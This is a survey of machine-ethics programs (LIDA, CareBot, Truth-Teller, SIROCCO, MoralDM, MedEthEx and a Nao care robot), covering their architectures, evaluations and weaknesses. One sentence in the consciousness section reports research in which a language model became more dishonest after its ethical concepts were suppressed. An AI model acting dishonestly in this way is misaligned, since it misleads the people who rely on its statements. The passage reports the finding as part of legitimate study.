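Some decisions require the agent to consider what would happen if it acted. Wallach and colleagues describe an architect who must fit a house onto a wooded plot and save as many trees as possible. She has learned sequences of internal actions for placing rooms in different positions, and others for judging the resulting plan by functional, aesthetic and moral criteria. In LIDA, these actions build and alter a model in the workspace over many cycles. The architect may think of an objection to a completed plan and move a wall to address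 it. She can compare several houses in this way before construction begins.

After the agent acts, it compares the result with what it predicted. LIDA creates an expectation codelet when it selects an action. The codelet looks for information about the outcome and becomes strongly active if the outcome differs from the prediction. The difference then becomes conscious, and the agent becomes more or less likely to repeat the action in similar situations.

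Wallach and colleagues say that this can contribute to moral development in an agent that has already included moral considerations in its choice and its expectations. If the office worker expects only to have Photoshop at home by the evening, and she does, she learns that copying works. She would learn something about whether it was wrong only if she had expected, for example, that nobody would lose by it, and then discovered that somebody had. The mechanism can correct an agent's beliefs about the moral effects of its actions, but it cannot by itself make the agent care about those effects.

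### What the 2010 paper leaves untested

The 2010 paper presents a design and reports no moral experiment. Nobody ran the Photoshop example on a computer or compared LIDA's moral decisions with those of people. Wallach and colleagues state that their solutions to the remaining problems would at first be "only theories with no proof of concept". They write that somebody would have to build and test a complete LIDA to know whether it would have the moral acumen of a moral agent.

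They acknowledge that LIDA had no theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and intend, although Franklin had worked on how to add one. They also acknowledge that LIDA might not scale up to complicated scenarios. Proposers and objectors might be too simple to capture how people experience a conflict between rules, and an account of one agent's mind might omit too much of the social side of morality.

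They also cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who argues that a moral decision requires appreciating the tension between one's own interests and the needs of others, and that this ability will be very hard to build into a machine. The Photoshop example partly supports his objection. The agent represents an act, a rule and several excuses, but it doesn't represent the company that made the software as somebody with something to lose. The debate has the same form as one about whether to drink orange juice or beer. Wallach and colleagues would reply that this similarity is their thesis. They would then need to show that a general mechanism can represent another person's interests as something more than another item that attracts or repels the agent.

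The design is at least specific enough to test. If it describes people correctly, a tighter deadline should make them more likely to act against a weak scruple, and repeated deliberation about the same rule should eventually make the forbidden option less likely to come to mind. Psychologists could look for both effects before LIDA is complete.

### A simulated care robot

Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin brought LIDA closer to a working moral agent with CareBot, a simulated robot that looks after elderly or disabled people. They describe it in "Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture", a chapter of Trappl's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015). They simplify the ethics by restricting what the robot can do, since a machine with a few functions in one setting does not need a theory that covers all of human life.

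Madl and Franklin proposed restrictions at four levels. The simplest are physical, such as a limit on the robot's speed or strength. At the reactive level, designers can limit the robot to safe actions, so that a command to move an arm never produces a full swing. They can also let negative feelings inhibit harmful actions. At the deliberative level, the robot can recall rules and simulate the results of its options. At the metacognitive level, it might examine the rules themselves, for example by applying Kant's categorical imperative. Madl and Franklin considered this beyond the computing power and cognitive models of the time.

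The version they ran used only the physical and reactive restrictions. CareBot moves around a two-dimensional world that contains patients, a kitchen, a power outlet, food, drinks and medicine. It has simple simulated sight and hearing. It fetches things for patients, alerts a human carer if it detects no vital signs, recharges itself and tries to avoid obstacles. It moves at a limited speed and carries only light objects.

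In Madl and Franklin's example, CareBot has reached a patient to deliver food when another patient calls out. Two coalitions compete for consciousness, one about delivering the food and the other about the call. Madl and Franklin expect the first to win, and the robot then hands over the food. If the call signalled a medical emergency, a special detector would give the second coalition much more activation, and CareBot would go to the other patient. All of this happens in a single cognitive cycle, without deliberation.

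The choice matters morally because it determines who gets help first. But the designers made the moral judgement when they decided how strongly the emergency detector should respond. In Moor's terms, this part of CareBot is closer to an implicit ethical agent, which has safety built into it, than to an explicit one, which reasons about what to do.

Madl and Franklin describe a harder case but do not implement it. The first patient has diabetes and has asked for a dessert with a dangerous amount of sugar. Their simplest solution is to add a detector for sugary food that activates a feeling of concern, and a scheme that responds to concern by calling a carer. The carer could then explain the danger or suggest something else to eat.

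If no carer is available, the robot has to decide whether to respect the patient's wishes or protect her health. To do this, LIDA would have to deliberate fully, simulating outcomes and using knowledge of how sugar affects diabetics. LIDA could not yet deliberate, and the part of its workspace for trying out actions was not developed enough. CareBot therefore stops before the only point in the story where two moral considerations conflict and no human can decide between them.

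Madl and Franklin foresee a further difficulty with theories such as utilitarianism, which would require the robot to simulate how each affected person would feel after each possible action. They suggest limiting both the number of people and the time. Beyond those limits, the robot's built-in feelings would take over, so the least reflective part of the system would handle the most complicated dilemmas.

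Madl and Franklin's most practical proposal is to apply test-driven development, a common software engineering method, to morality. In this method, programmers write a test for each feature before they write the feature, and repeat all the tests after every change. A test for when a patient falls, for example, might require the robot to call for help and check the patient for injuries. Suppose programmers later added an instruction to recharge when the battery was low. If the robot then went off to recharge while someone lay on the floor, it would fail the old test, and the programmers would know that the new instruction needed a limit.

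They suggest drawing the tests from legal cases and from the collections of real bioethics cases that UNESCO publishes for teaching. This would let designers start work before philosophers agree on a theory. The robot could also repeat the tests while in service and switch itself off if it failed any.

The chapter reports no results from moral tests of this kind on any robot. The method would be good at catching changes that spoil behaviour the designers have thought about. It would be less useful for situations they had not foreseen, which are the ones that made researchers want moral machines. Switching off is not always safe either, because a patient may be depending on the robot.

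### Whether moral decisions need consciousness

CareBot becomes "conscious" of a patient's call in LIDA's limited sense, meaning that the system broadcasts information about the call to its other processes. In 2011, Wallach and colleagues argued that consciousness in this functional sense contributes to most moral decisions, and perhaps all. They defined a moral choice broadly, as any choice influenced by considering its effects on others.

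They begin by conceding that a machine without consciousness can make moral decisions in many situations by applying rules to the information it has. Their argument concerns agents in complicated surroundings, which have to notice that a situation is ethically significant and pick out what matters in it. These agents must also judge whether they know enough, look for more information if they do not, and work out what other agents intend, all in time to act. The relevant information comes from many separate processes. In LIDA, the competition for consciousness and the broadcast bring it together, and a series of broadcasts allows the agent to compare possible actions. Moral decisions therefore depend on consciousness for the same reason that other difficult decisions do.

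Psychological research seems at first to count against this. According to Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, quick emotional intuitions produce most moral behaviour, and conscious reasoning plays a much smaller part. Experimenters have also altered people's moral behaviour with small changes to the situation or with priming, in which an earlier stimulus influences a later response without the person realising it.

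LIDA can accommodate much of this evidence because it separates conscious information from conscious choice. Someone who sees a stranger drop some shopping and immediately bends down to help is conscious of the stranger but has not deliberated. Wallach and colleagues call such quick responses judgements and include them in the agent's moral decision-making system. LIDA can also accommodate priming, as long as the person is conscious of the situation, even if she is not aware of everything that affects her response.

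Alarms and automatized actions are harder to reconcile with the claim that all moral decisions are conscious, because both can bypass the broadcast in LIDA. For example, a driver may brake for a child before becoming conscious of the danger. If that counts as a moral decision, LIDA allows some moral decisions to be made without consciousness, so the claim is easier to defend for most moral decisions than for all of them.

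Using LIDA to support the argument has a more basic problem. Most of its decisions depend on a broadcast because its designers chose to send information that way. This shows that consciousness could have such a role, but a different program might combine the same information in a central planner, without competition or a broadcast. The obvious test would be to give the same moral cases to agents with and without a global workspace. Wallach and colleagues had no complete agent to test because nobody had fully implemented LIDA. Anthropic's later experiment on honesty comes closer to what is needed. In it, a language model became more dishonest when researchers suppressed ethical concepts in its workspace-like representations, but they removed only particular contents and left the workspace itself in place.

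Wallach and colleagues add an evolutionary argument, based on a hypothesis Wallach proposed in 2005. He suggests that consciousness and moral decision making evolved together because consciousness made it possible to assign value to ambiguous information. For example, when an animal sees a predator in the distance, the threat is too uncertain to trigger either flight or a return to feeding, so the animal keeps watching. It may learn that a predator that has just eaten is harmless for the moment, and go back to feeding its young while checking from time to time. Sustained attention has helped it to assign a value to what it saw and change its behaviour.

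The story gives a plausible reason for consciousness to have evolved, but the link with morality is weak. The animal is deciding how to stay safe and save energy. Wallach and colleagues call this a moral decision in the sense that it involves a form of valuing, but by that standard choosing where to look for water would be a moral decision too. Something more is needed to get from valuing to concern for others.

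The philosopher Steve Torrance raises a different objection. On what he calls the organic view, only biological organisms can be genuinely conscious, and moral agency requires a rationality based on empathy, which requires the ability to feel pleasure and pain. A broadcast inside a computer would therefore not be enough. Wallach and colleagues reply that empathy is necessary for responding well to some moral problems but not to all. They accept that, if Torrance is right, silicon machines will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy". Such a machine might infer from a patient's face and voice that she was in pain, and fetch help, without feeling anything for her. That would be adequate for much of CareBot's work, but it would not make the robot a moral agent in Torrance's sense.

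At the end of the paper, Wallach and colleagues propose that nothing should count as a fully conscious agent unless it can make moral decisions. They admit that they have not argued for this directly, and their other arguments, which are meant to show that moral decisions need consciousness, do not support it. Even if moral decisions do need consciousness, a creature could be conscious without making any, as a newborn baby in pain appears to be.

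## Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and MoralDM: reasoning by comparing cases

In LIDA's software example, the office worker thinks of the rule against stealing because she already associates copying with theft. The rule doesn't mention software or licences, so someone without that association would have to work out the connection, probably by comparing cases. Copying a program without paying resembles taking a boxed copy from a shop, since the maker loses a sale either way. It also resembles photocopying a few pages of a library book, since nobody loses anything they already had. Whether the rule applies depends on which resemblance matters more.

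Case-based reasoning means handling a new problem by comparing it with earlier ones. In *Case-based reasoning and law*, Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) trace the computer version partly to research on artificial intelligence and law. A lawyer, for example, argues that her client's situation is like one that a court decided favourably and unlike another decided unfavourably. Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and MoralDM apply this kind of reasoning to ethics. They reason from individual cases, whereas some other programs use cases to learn a general principle.

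### Why ethicists compare cases

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, call practical ethics a "weak analytic" domain, meaning that people must justify their decisions but cannot prove them. A principle such as fairness is too abstract for anyone to deduce an answer from it. In the 1980s some medical ethicists therefore revived casuistry, the old practice of settling moral problems by comparing them with clearer ones.

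In 1988, Carson Strong published a procedure for making moral decisions by comparing cases. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to tell a frail patient that his illness is incurable. She first identifies the principles and professional duties that bear on the situation, such as respecting the patient's right to know and sparing him harm, and lists her options. She then works out the morally relevant ways in which cases of this kind differ, such as whether the patient has asked. For each option, she looks for a paradigm, an actual or invented case in which that option would clearly be justified, and identifies the principle that justifies it. Finally, she decides which paradigm her own case is closest to.

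Comparing cases suits people who disagree about moral theory, because a Kantian and a utilitarian can often agree that a particular lie was wrong. It also makes vague principles more concrete, since past decisions show how people have applied them. But any two cases are alike in countless ways, and somebody has to decide which similarities matter. Past decisions can also be wrong, in which case there is no merit in being consistent with them.

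### Truth-Teller

Truth-Teller makes the kind of comparison that Strong's last step requires, but does not carry out the rest of his procedure. The program takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and produces a short text on how they are alike and how they differ, but gives no verdict on what anyone should do.

In McLaren and Ashley's main example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

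Truth-Teller works from a hand-made network for each case, not from these descriptions. The network lists the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The relationships come from a hierarchy of about 80 types, such as family members or seller and customer. The reasons come from another hierarchy, which is based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying* and has four top-level headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

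The program first aligns the two cases by matching their reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the players on other teams are entitled to a game played by the rules. These reasons differ, but both come under fairness, so the program links them. Terry could also set the children an example of honesty, and nothing in Victor's case corresponds to that.

Next, the program labels each reason. A reason is altruistic if it benefits somebody other than the person deciding, and principled if an ethical principle supports it. Other labels record how much is at stake and how much trust and duty the relationship involves. One reason is stronger than another if more is at stake, or if it ranks higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. Victor's fairness reason is stronger than Terry's because clients trust their lawyer more than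 rival teams trust a coach. This rule needs no numerical weights, but it cannot rank two reasons if the stakes are equal and one involves more trust while the other is more altruistic.

The program then chooses what to mention based on which of five types of comparison the pair belongs to. Victor and Terry share general reasons both for and against telling the truth, so the text begins with the similarities and then gives arguments for each man having the better reason to be honest. The argument for Victor is that his client trusts him. The arguments for Terry are that children are watching, the competitive advantage is probably small, and none of his motives for honesty is selfish, whereas Victor might be honest partly to win goodwill.

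The program produces a quite different text when it compares Victor with Josh. A murderer has asked Josh where to find his ex-wife, who is Josh's neighbour. Because a life is at stake only in Josh's case, Truth-Teller classes the two cases as hard to compare and begins with that difference. It does not argue which man has more reason to tell the truth. In the last stage of every comparison, the program turns the selected points into sentences.

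### How ethicists graded the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade 22 comparisons as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. Truth-Teller had written 20 of them, for randomly selected pairs of cases. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written one each. The ethicists knew that the set included comparisons by both people and the program, but not how many people had written, or which ones. In a second test, the ethicists gave one set of grades to five Truth-Teller comparisons together, each between Victor's case and a different one. The table shows the mean grades out of 10.

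| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller about Victor, graded as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human texts scored higher on average, and one of them received the highest mean grade on all three scales. The other averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts scored higher than it on every scale. McLaren and Ashley conclude that the program was "somewhat successful" and that its comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's.

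McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are too few to establish how well people do the task. The human writers also compared different pairs of cases than the program did, and their pairs may have been easier. Strong, one of the five graders, is an ethicist who recommends comparing cases and may well have favored a program that does so. McLaren and Ashley attribute the better grades in the second test partly to its format, because seeing one case compared with five others made it easier for the graders to notice that the program adapted its approach.

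Several graders objected that the program never posed "what if" questions, such as whether Victor could consult a more experienced colleague. Graders also tended to doubt its abstract matches, and one questioned grouping a gain in professional status with a financial gain under "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley suggest that people may normally look for exact matches between reasons when they compare dilemmas. If so, the hierarchy that lets Truth-Teller connect a law office with a baseball team is a doubtful model of human thought, though it is useful engineering.

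### SIROCCO

McLaren and Ashley next turned to real rulings. The US National Society of Professional Engineers has a Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on how engineers should behave. In each opinion the board describes the facts, discusses the relevant parts of the society's code of ethics and gives its conclusions.

The code requires engineers to hold public safety paramount, for example, but writing down the exact conditions under which this requirement applies would be very hard. Philosophers would call a list of such conditions an intensional definition, while an extensional definition lists the things to which a term applies. After studying hundreds of opinions, McLaren and Ashley (2000) hypothesised that the board had been defining its principles extensionally, by linking them to particular facts each time it explained a decision.

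SIROCCO uses those links to find material relevant to a new case. Suppose an engineer discovers dangerous wiring in a block of flats and the client wants her report kept confidential. The user enters the facts in a restricted language, and the program looks for past cases with similar facts. A quick search selects candidates, and a slower comparison then checks how the facts fit together. If the board had linked a concealed danger to the provision on public safety in the closest cases, SIROCCO would suggest that provision and those cases. It might also suggest a provision on confidentiality that supports the client's request.

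McLaren tested SIROCCO's suggestions by giving it the facts of a case and checking how well it predicted which code provisions and earlier cases the board had cited. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) reports that SIROCCO outperformed both a version of itself without the links between principles and facts and a program that searched the full text of the opinions.

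The comparison with the reduced version is the more informative of the two because the links were the only difference. It supports the hypothesis that the board's explanations contain usable information about what its principles mean. However, if SIROCCO suggested a relevant provision that the board had overlooked, the test would count it as a mistake. The test therefore measures agreement with one professional body, whose members presumably also try to be consistent with their own precedents.

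SIROCCO does not give a verdict. McLaren and Ashley (1999) intended it to help engineers and students analyse new cases themselves. In a later essay, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren points out that ethical principles are too abstract for easy deduction and that philosophers have never agreed on the best theory. To decide the wiring case, a program would have to weigh safety against confidentiality, and the retrieved opinions alone do not provide a method for this. Leaving the decision to the engineer avoids this problem, although the precedents the program shows her still influence her.

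### MoralDM and protected values

MoralDM does choose between actions. Morteza Dehghani, Emmett Tomai, Ken Forbus and Matthew Klenk of Northwestern University built it to predict what people decide, whether or not they decide well.

MoralDM is based on psychological research into protected values, also called sacred values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Human life is the usual example, but a nature reserve or a piece of land can also be protected in this way. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) explain in *MoralDM* that these values concern acts more than outcomes. Somebody who holds one would often rather do nothing and let a larger harm happen than cause a smaller harm herself. The numbers involved also matter less to her, an effect psychologists call quantity insensitivity. Both the values and the strength of the effect vary between cultures.

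The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested this in 1999 with a set of dilemmas. In one, a convoy of trucks is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting the trucks to a second, larger camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants would not divert them. In another, moving money from one road safety programme to another would prevent 200 deaths a year but lead to 50 others, and again most participants refused.

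### From text to a formal case

MoralDM needs each story in predicate calculus, a logical notation for stating the properties of things and the relations between them. The team first rewrites the story in simplified English. The language program EA NLU then translates it, and the experimenters choose among the interpretations it produces. The vocabulary comes from a knowledge base of 1.2 million facts about everyday objects, people and events.

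For the convoy, the translation includes statements that an order sends the trucks to a camp, causes some people to die and saves others. EA NLU also infers from the word "you" and the possibility of giving an order that the reader faces a choice between ordering and doing nothing, with known consequences either way.

The team adopted this method to reduce what they call tailorability, the risk that researchers will represent a case in whatever way makes their program give the desired answer. Several projects share EA NLU, and its knowledge base comes from outside, so its conventions were not designed for moral dilemmas. This leaves less room for tailoring than Truth-Teller's hand-made networks did, but the experimenters still choose the simplified wording and the interpretation.

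### How a protected value changes the comparison

MoralDM compares outcomes by order of magnitude. Two outcomes A and B count as close when

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

and as distant when the difference is greater than that. The number k lies between 0 and 1, and a higher k makes the program less sensitive to quantity.

In the convoy example, 100 people die if the trucks change course and 1,000 die if they do not, a difference of 900. With k at 0.5, the limit is 500, so the program treats the outcomes as distant. With k at 0.95, the limit is 950, and the program treats a tenfold difference in deaths as negligible. A protected value raises k, which makes the program less sensitive to the difference in deaths.

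*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) gives a fuller account of the calculation. The program first sets k to 1 − |a|/|b|, where a and b are the utilities of the two options. For 100 and 1,000 deaths this gives 0.9, exactly on the boundary between close and distant. The program then adds ε to k if the case involves a protected value and subtracts it if not. When k is below ½, ε is k/(1 − k); otherwise it is (1 − k)/k.

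However, their worked example does not follow from these formulas. They count 1,000 people saved and 100 dead as a utility of 900 for diverting the trucks, and give inaction a utility of −900. This makes k zero, so ε should also be zero, but they report it as 1. Even with k at its maximum, the two utilities could not count as close, because they are 1,800 apart and the limit is only 900. Ignoring the minus sign does not help, because the utilities would then be equal and the protected value would make no difference. The program may have used a calculation slightly different from the published one.

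The way an action causes harm also affects k. In a scenario from Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich (2007), a bomb in a restaurant threatens nine guests. People were more willing to throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, than to throw one guest onto the bomb. MoralDM adjusts k for this difference, and for whether the harm is direct or indirect. The two papers conflict on whether indirect harm makes the program more or less sensitive to quantity.

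After comparing the outcomes, the program applies a few rules. If the case involves no protected value, or if the outcomes are distant, it picks the option with the highest utility. If the case involves a protected value and the outcomes are close, it picks the option that does not violate the value. For the convoy, that means leaving the trucks alone.

In MoralDM, a large enough difference in outcomes can therefore override a protected value. By the standard definition, such values rule out trade-offs whatever the consequences. MoralDM's treatment may be closer to how people behave, since someone who would not sacrifice one person to save ten might do so to save a million. The experiments on MoralDM did not examine at what point people accept such trade-offs.

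### Reasoning by structural analogy

While the rules run, a second module compares the new case with every solved case in memory. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that people draw analogies by matching relations more than surface features. For example, a famine and a road safety budget have little in common on the surface, but in both, moving a resource from one group to another saves the larger group and lets the smaller one die.

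The engine pairs the corresponding parts of the two stories and looks for anything in the old case that the new one lacks, which in this example is the decision. MoralDM left the road safety money where it was, so the engine infers that MoralDM should also leave the convoy alone.

The module accepts such an inference only if the cases are similar enough and the relation between outcomes, close or distant, is the same in both. Each accepted analogy counts as one vote, and average similarity breaks ties. If the rules and the analogies give different answers, MoralDM uses the answer from the rules. If only one module produces an answer, MoralDM uses that answer.

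### How well MoralDM matched people

Dehghani and colleagues tested the program on all four scenarios from Waldmann and Dieterich and all 12 from Ritov and Baron. For each scenario, the program's memory held the solved versions of the others from the same study. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the majority of the participants.

| Result | Waldmann and Dieterich | Ritov and Baron |
|---|---|---|
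| Rules and analogy both correct | 3 | 8 |
| Rules correct, analogy wrong | 1 | 0 |
| No answer from rules, analogy correct | 0 | 3 |
| Neither module successful | 0 | 1 |
| **MoralDM correct** | **4 of 4** | **11 of 12** |

The rules and analogies together matched people in 15 of the 16 scenarios. The rules alone would have matched in 12 and the analogies alone in 14. The rules failed in a scenario about Israeli settlements because no rule stated that many Israelis regard the land as a protected value. Analogies to stored cases, such as one about a nature reserve, matched people in three of the four scenarios where the rules failed.

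In another test, Dehghani and colleagues gave MoralDM eight scenarios from the same two studies, and it stored each correct decision as it went. Its decisions matched people's in all eight. The analogy module failed three times, once because its memory was still empty and twice because no stored case had a similar causal structure.

They then tried this module with all 254 possible selections of one to seven of the eight solved cases. With more cases in memory, the module answered more often and gave more correct answers. Its share of wrong answers went from 18 to 25 per cent, a change too small to be statistically significant.

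The team's choice of scenarios makes the scores look better than they are. In all eight cases of the second test, people had preferred the option with the lower total utility. A one-line program that always picked the lower total would also have scored eight out of eight. Every case also involved a protected value, so neither test shows whether MoralDM switches to counting lives when people do. A more demanding test would mix these dilemmas with others in which most people accept the trade. It could also check whether the program has trouble choosing when people are evenly divided, which a score based on majorities does not measure.

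Even a much better score would not show whether people decide this way. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, call MoralDM's method of comparing a new case with everything in memory "cognitively implausible" for a memory of human size. They tried a version that first retrieves a few promising cases, as people presumably do. Psychologists could test whether people decide by analogy. If they do, someone who has just approved a similar trade should be more willing to divert the convoy than someone who has just rejected one.

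Professional ethicists graded Truth-Teller's comparisons and found most of them acceptable, but the grades don't show that the ethicists would make the comparisons in the same way. SIROCCO provides more evidence of how experts actually work, because it drew on explanations that a board had written for its own purposes.

### Who noticed the moral problem?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* distinguishes perceiving the morally relevant facts, such as someone's need for medical help, from reasoning about what to do. For all three programs, the people who encoded the cases did much of this perceiving.

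Victor's story is three sentences long and states no reasons. The network that represents it in Truth-Teller contains six, including the client's right to know, a possible future harm, Victor's professional status and the money he would earn. A reader who could list these reasons would already understand most of what makes Victor's position difficult. The program then makes a useful comparison between them and Terry's reasons, but it cannot include any that the encoder missed.

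SIROCCO's restricted language has a form of the same problem, because two people may describe the same events differently and so retrieve different precedents. McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to make encoding more consistent, and tested how much small changes in a description affected the first phase of retrieval.

Much of the work in using MoralDM is rewriting the stories in simplified English. Ritov and Baron's original story says that 100 people in the first camp "will die as a result", while the simplified version says that the order "will cause 100 people to die". This small change states outright the causal link on which the protected value depends. EA NLU also could not translate eight of Ritov and Baron's 12 scenarios, so the researchers encoded those by hand. MoralDM's 11 correct answers in that study are therefore little evidence of whether it could handle a story in ordinary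 English.

Language models can now take over some of the encoding. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a system that builds on SIROCCO and uses language models to extract roles, principles, obligations and other components from a case. The system extracted more than 130 items from one opinion of the engineers' board about the use of artificial intelligence in engineering, including the obligation to verify AI-generated designs. A user checks the results, and in this example corrected five definitions and one causal chain.

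Rauch and Weber report no test of how accurate or complete the extraction is. The text they used contains the board's ethical analysis as well as the facts, so the board had already pointed out much of what mattered. To test whether the system can recognise a moral problem itself, researchers would have to give it only the facts and compare its findings with the board's.

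## MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth: learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

SIROCCO finds precedents relevant to an engineer's problem, but the engineer must still weigh safety against confidentiality. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson wanted a program that would do the weighing. They collected cases in which ethicists agree about the right action and had a computer work out a general principle that gives the same verdicts. The program could then apply the principle to new cases.

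They began with a simpler, utilitarian program called Jeremy. For each person an action affects, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it is, scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. An action that is very likely to please one person somewhat (0.8 × 1) and somewhat likely to displease another very much (0.5 × −2) scores −0.2. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, argue that a machine can follow this theory at least as well as a person who has the same information. But they rejected the theory because it would allow killing one person to save five.

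Anderson and colleagues preferred Ross's prima facie duties. Ross told people to use their intuition when duties conflict, but Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they already want to do. To resolve such conflicts, they borrowed the method of reflective equilibrium from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person repeatedly revises general principles and judgements about particular cases in light of each other.

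### Scoring a refusal of treatment

Their program MedEthEx advises health workers on a single dilemma: whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try to change the patient's mind.

The program uses three duties from a standard medical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands his situation and is free from outside pressure and from internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 if it seriously violates the duty to +2 if it satisfies the duty as fully as possible.

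In one case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. Accepting his refusal allows some harm (−1), loses him some benefit (−1) and respects a decision that is not fully autonomous (+1). Trying again to persuade him scores +1, +1 and −1. The ethicists judged that the clinician should try again. Subtracting the scores of the worse option from those of the better one gives 2, 2 and −2, and the program keeps only these three differences from the case.

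Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four such cases. They took the right answers from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would save his life; long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that would relieve some symptoms; false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
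| Chemotherapy; denial that he has cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth; probable depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The program also derives a negative example from each case. If trying again is better than accepting, then accepting is not better than trying again, so the program reverses the three signs and treats the result as an example its rule must exclude.

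### From four cases to a principle

MedEthEx learns its rule by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical conditions that are true of every positive example and false of every negative one. Each condition is a minimum value for one of the three differences. A set of these minimums forms a clause, and one action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause.

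Writing H, G and A for the differences in avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy, and leaving out conditions that are always true, the program learned four clauses:

1. A ≥ 3
2. H ≥ −1, G ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
3. H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
4. G ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

For the cancer patient, trying again has the differences 2, 2 and −2, which satisfy the third clause. Accepting his refusal has the differences −2, −2 and 2, which satisfy none of the clauses. In words, the principle is that a clinician should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

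The dilemma has only 18 possible versions, since the harm at stake has three levels (absent, moderate or severe), the benefit has three corresponding levels, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. Four were training cases, and the rule decided the other 14. The rule calls for accepting all nine fully autonomous refusals, even when the patient will die. It calls for challenging seven of the other nine and accepting the two in which there is no harm to prevent and little or nothing to gain.

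Anderson and colleagues think the principle supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. In the only training case where harm justifies a challenge, the patient also stands to lose some benefit. A rule that required both would have fitted all four cases equally well. The program left out the second condition because it is built to put conditions on as few duties as possible. The principle may still be right, but an ethicist would have to judge a case of moderate harm with no benefit at stake to confirm it.

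### Why the program does not use weights

Anderson and colleagues say that weights cannot express how the duties relate. Two of their training cases are enough to rule out the simpler method of giving each duty a fixed weight and comparing totals. Let h, g and a be positive weights for the three duties. The cancer case requires 2h + 2g to be greater than 2a, so h + g must be greater than a. The antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4h + 4g, so h + g must also be less than three quarters of a, which is impossible when a is positive.

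However, this result depends on the scale. If respecting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The four clauses would also give the right answers on the new scale, because they depend only on whether each difference passes a threshold. The learned rule is therefore less sensitive than a weighted sum to the exact numbers on the scale.

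A rule also makes the program's advice easier to explain, because the program can show which clause decided a case and which training case produced that clause. A clinician who doubts the advice can then look at the original verdict and ask whether her patient's case is really similar to the training case.

### Nao, EthEl and the medication reminder

The Andersons next put a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they describe programming it to remind patients to take their medicine. Nao can walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk to her and e-mail an overseer, normally a doctor.

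The overseer tells the robot when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, as well as how much good the dose could do and how long before that benefit is lost. Nao uses these figures to calculate how far each option satisfies or violates the three duties, and recalculates as time passes. Reminding a patient too often, or reporting her too soon, violates her autonomy. Nao issues a reminder once reminding becomes preferable to waiting under the principle, and notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

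In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) assign numbers to one of the Andersons' examples. A medicine would make a patient slightly more comfortable, but she does not want it when the system reminds her to take it. Notifying the overseer scores 0 for harm, 1 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, while not notifying scores 0, −1 and 2. The differences in favour of not notifying are 0, −2 and 4, which satisfy MedEthEx's first clause, so the system does not notify the overseer. If missing the dose were dangerous, the balance would shift towards notifying as the hours passed.

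The robot's principle differs from MedEthEx's in omitting the condition that the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous. As the Andersons state it in Scientific American, a care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. If a patient refused a life-saving antibiotic for religious reasons, a doctor following MedEthEx's principle would accept the decision, but a robot following its own principle would challenge it. Such a challenge is easier to defend from a robot that can pass the matter to a doctor, who can find out why the patient is refusing, than it would be from the doctor.

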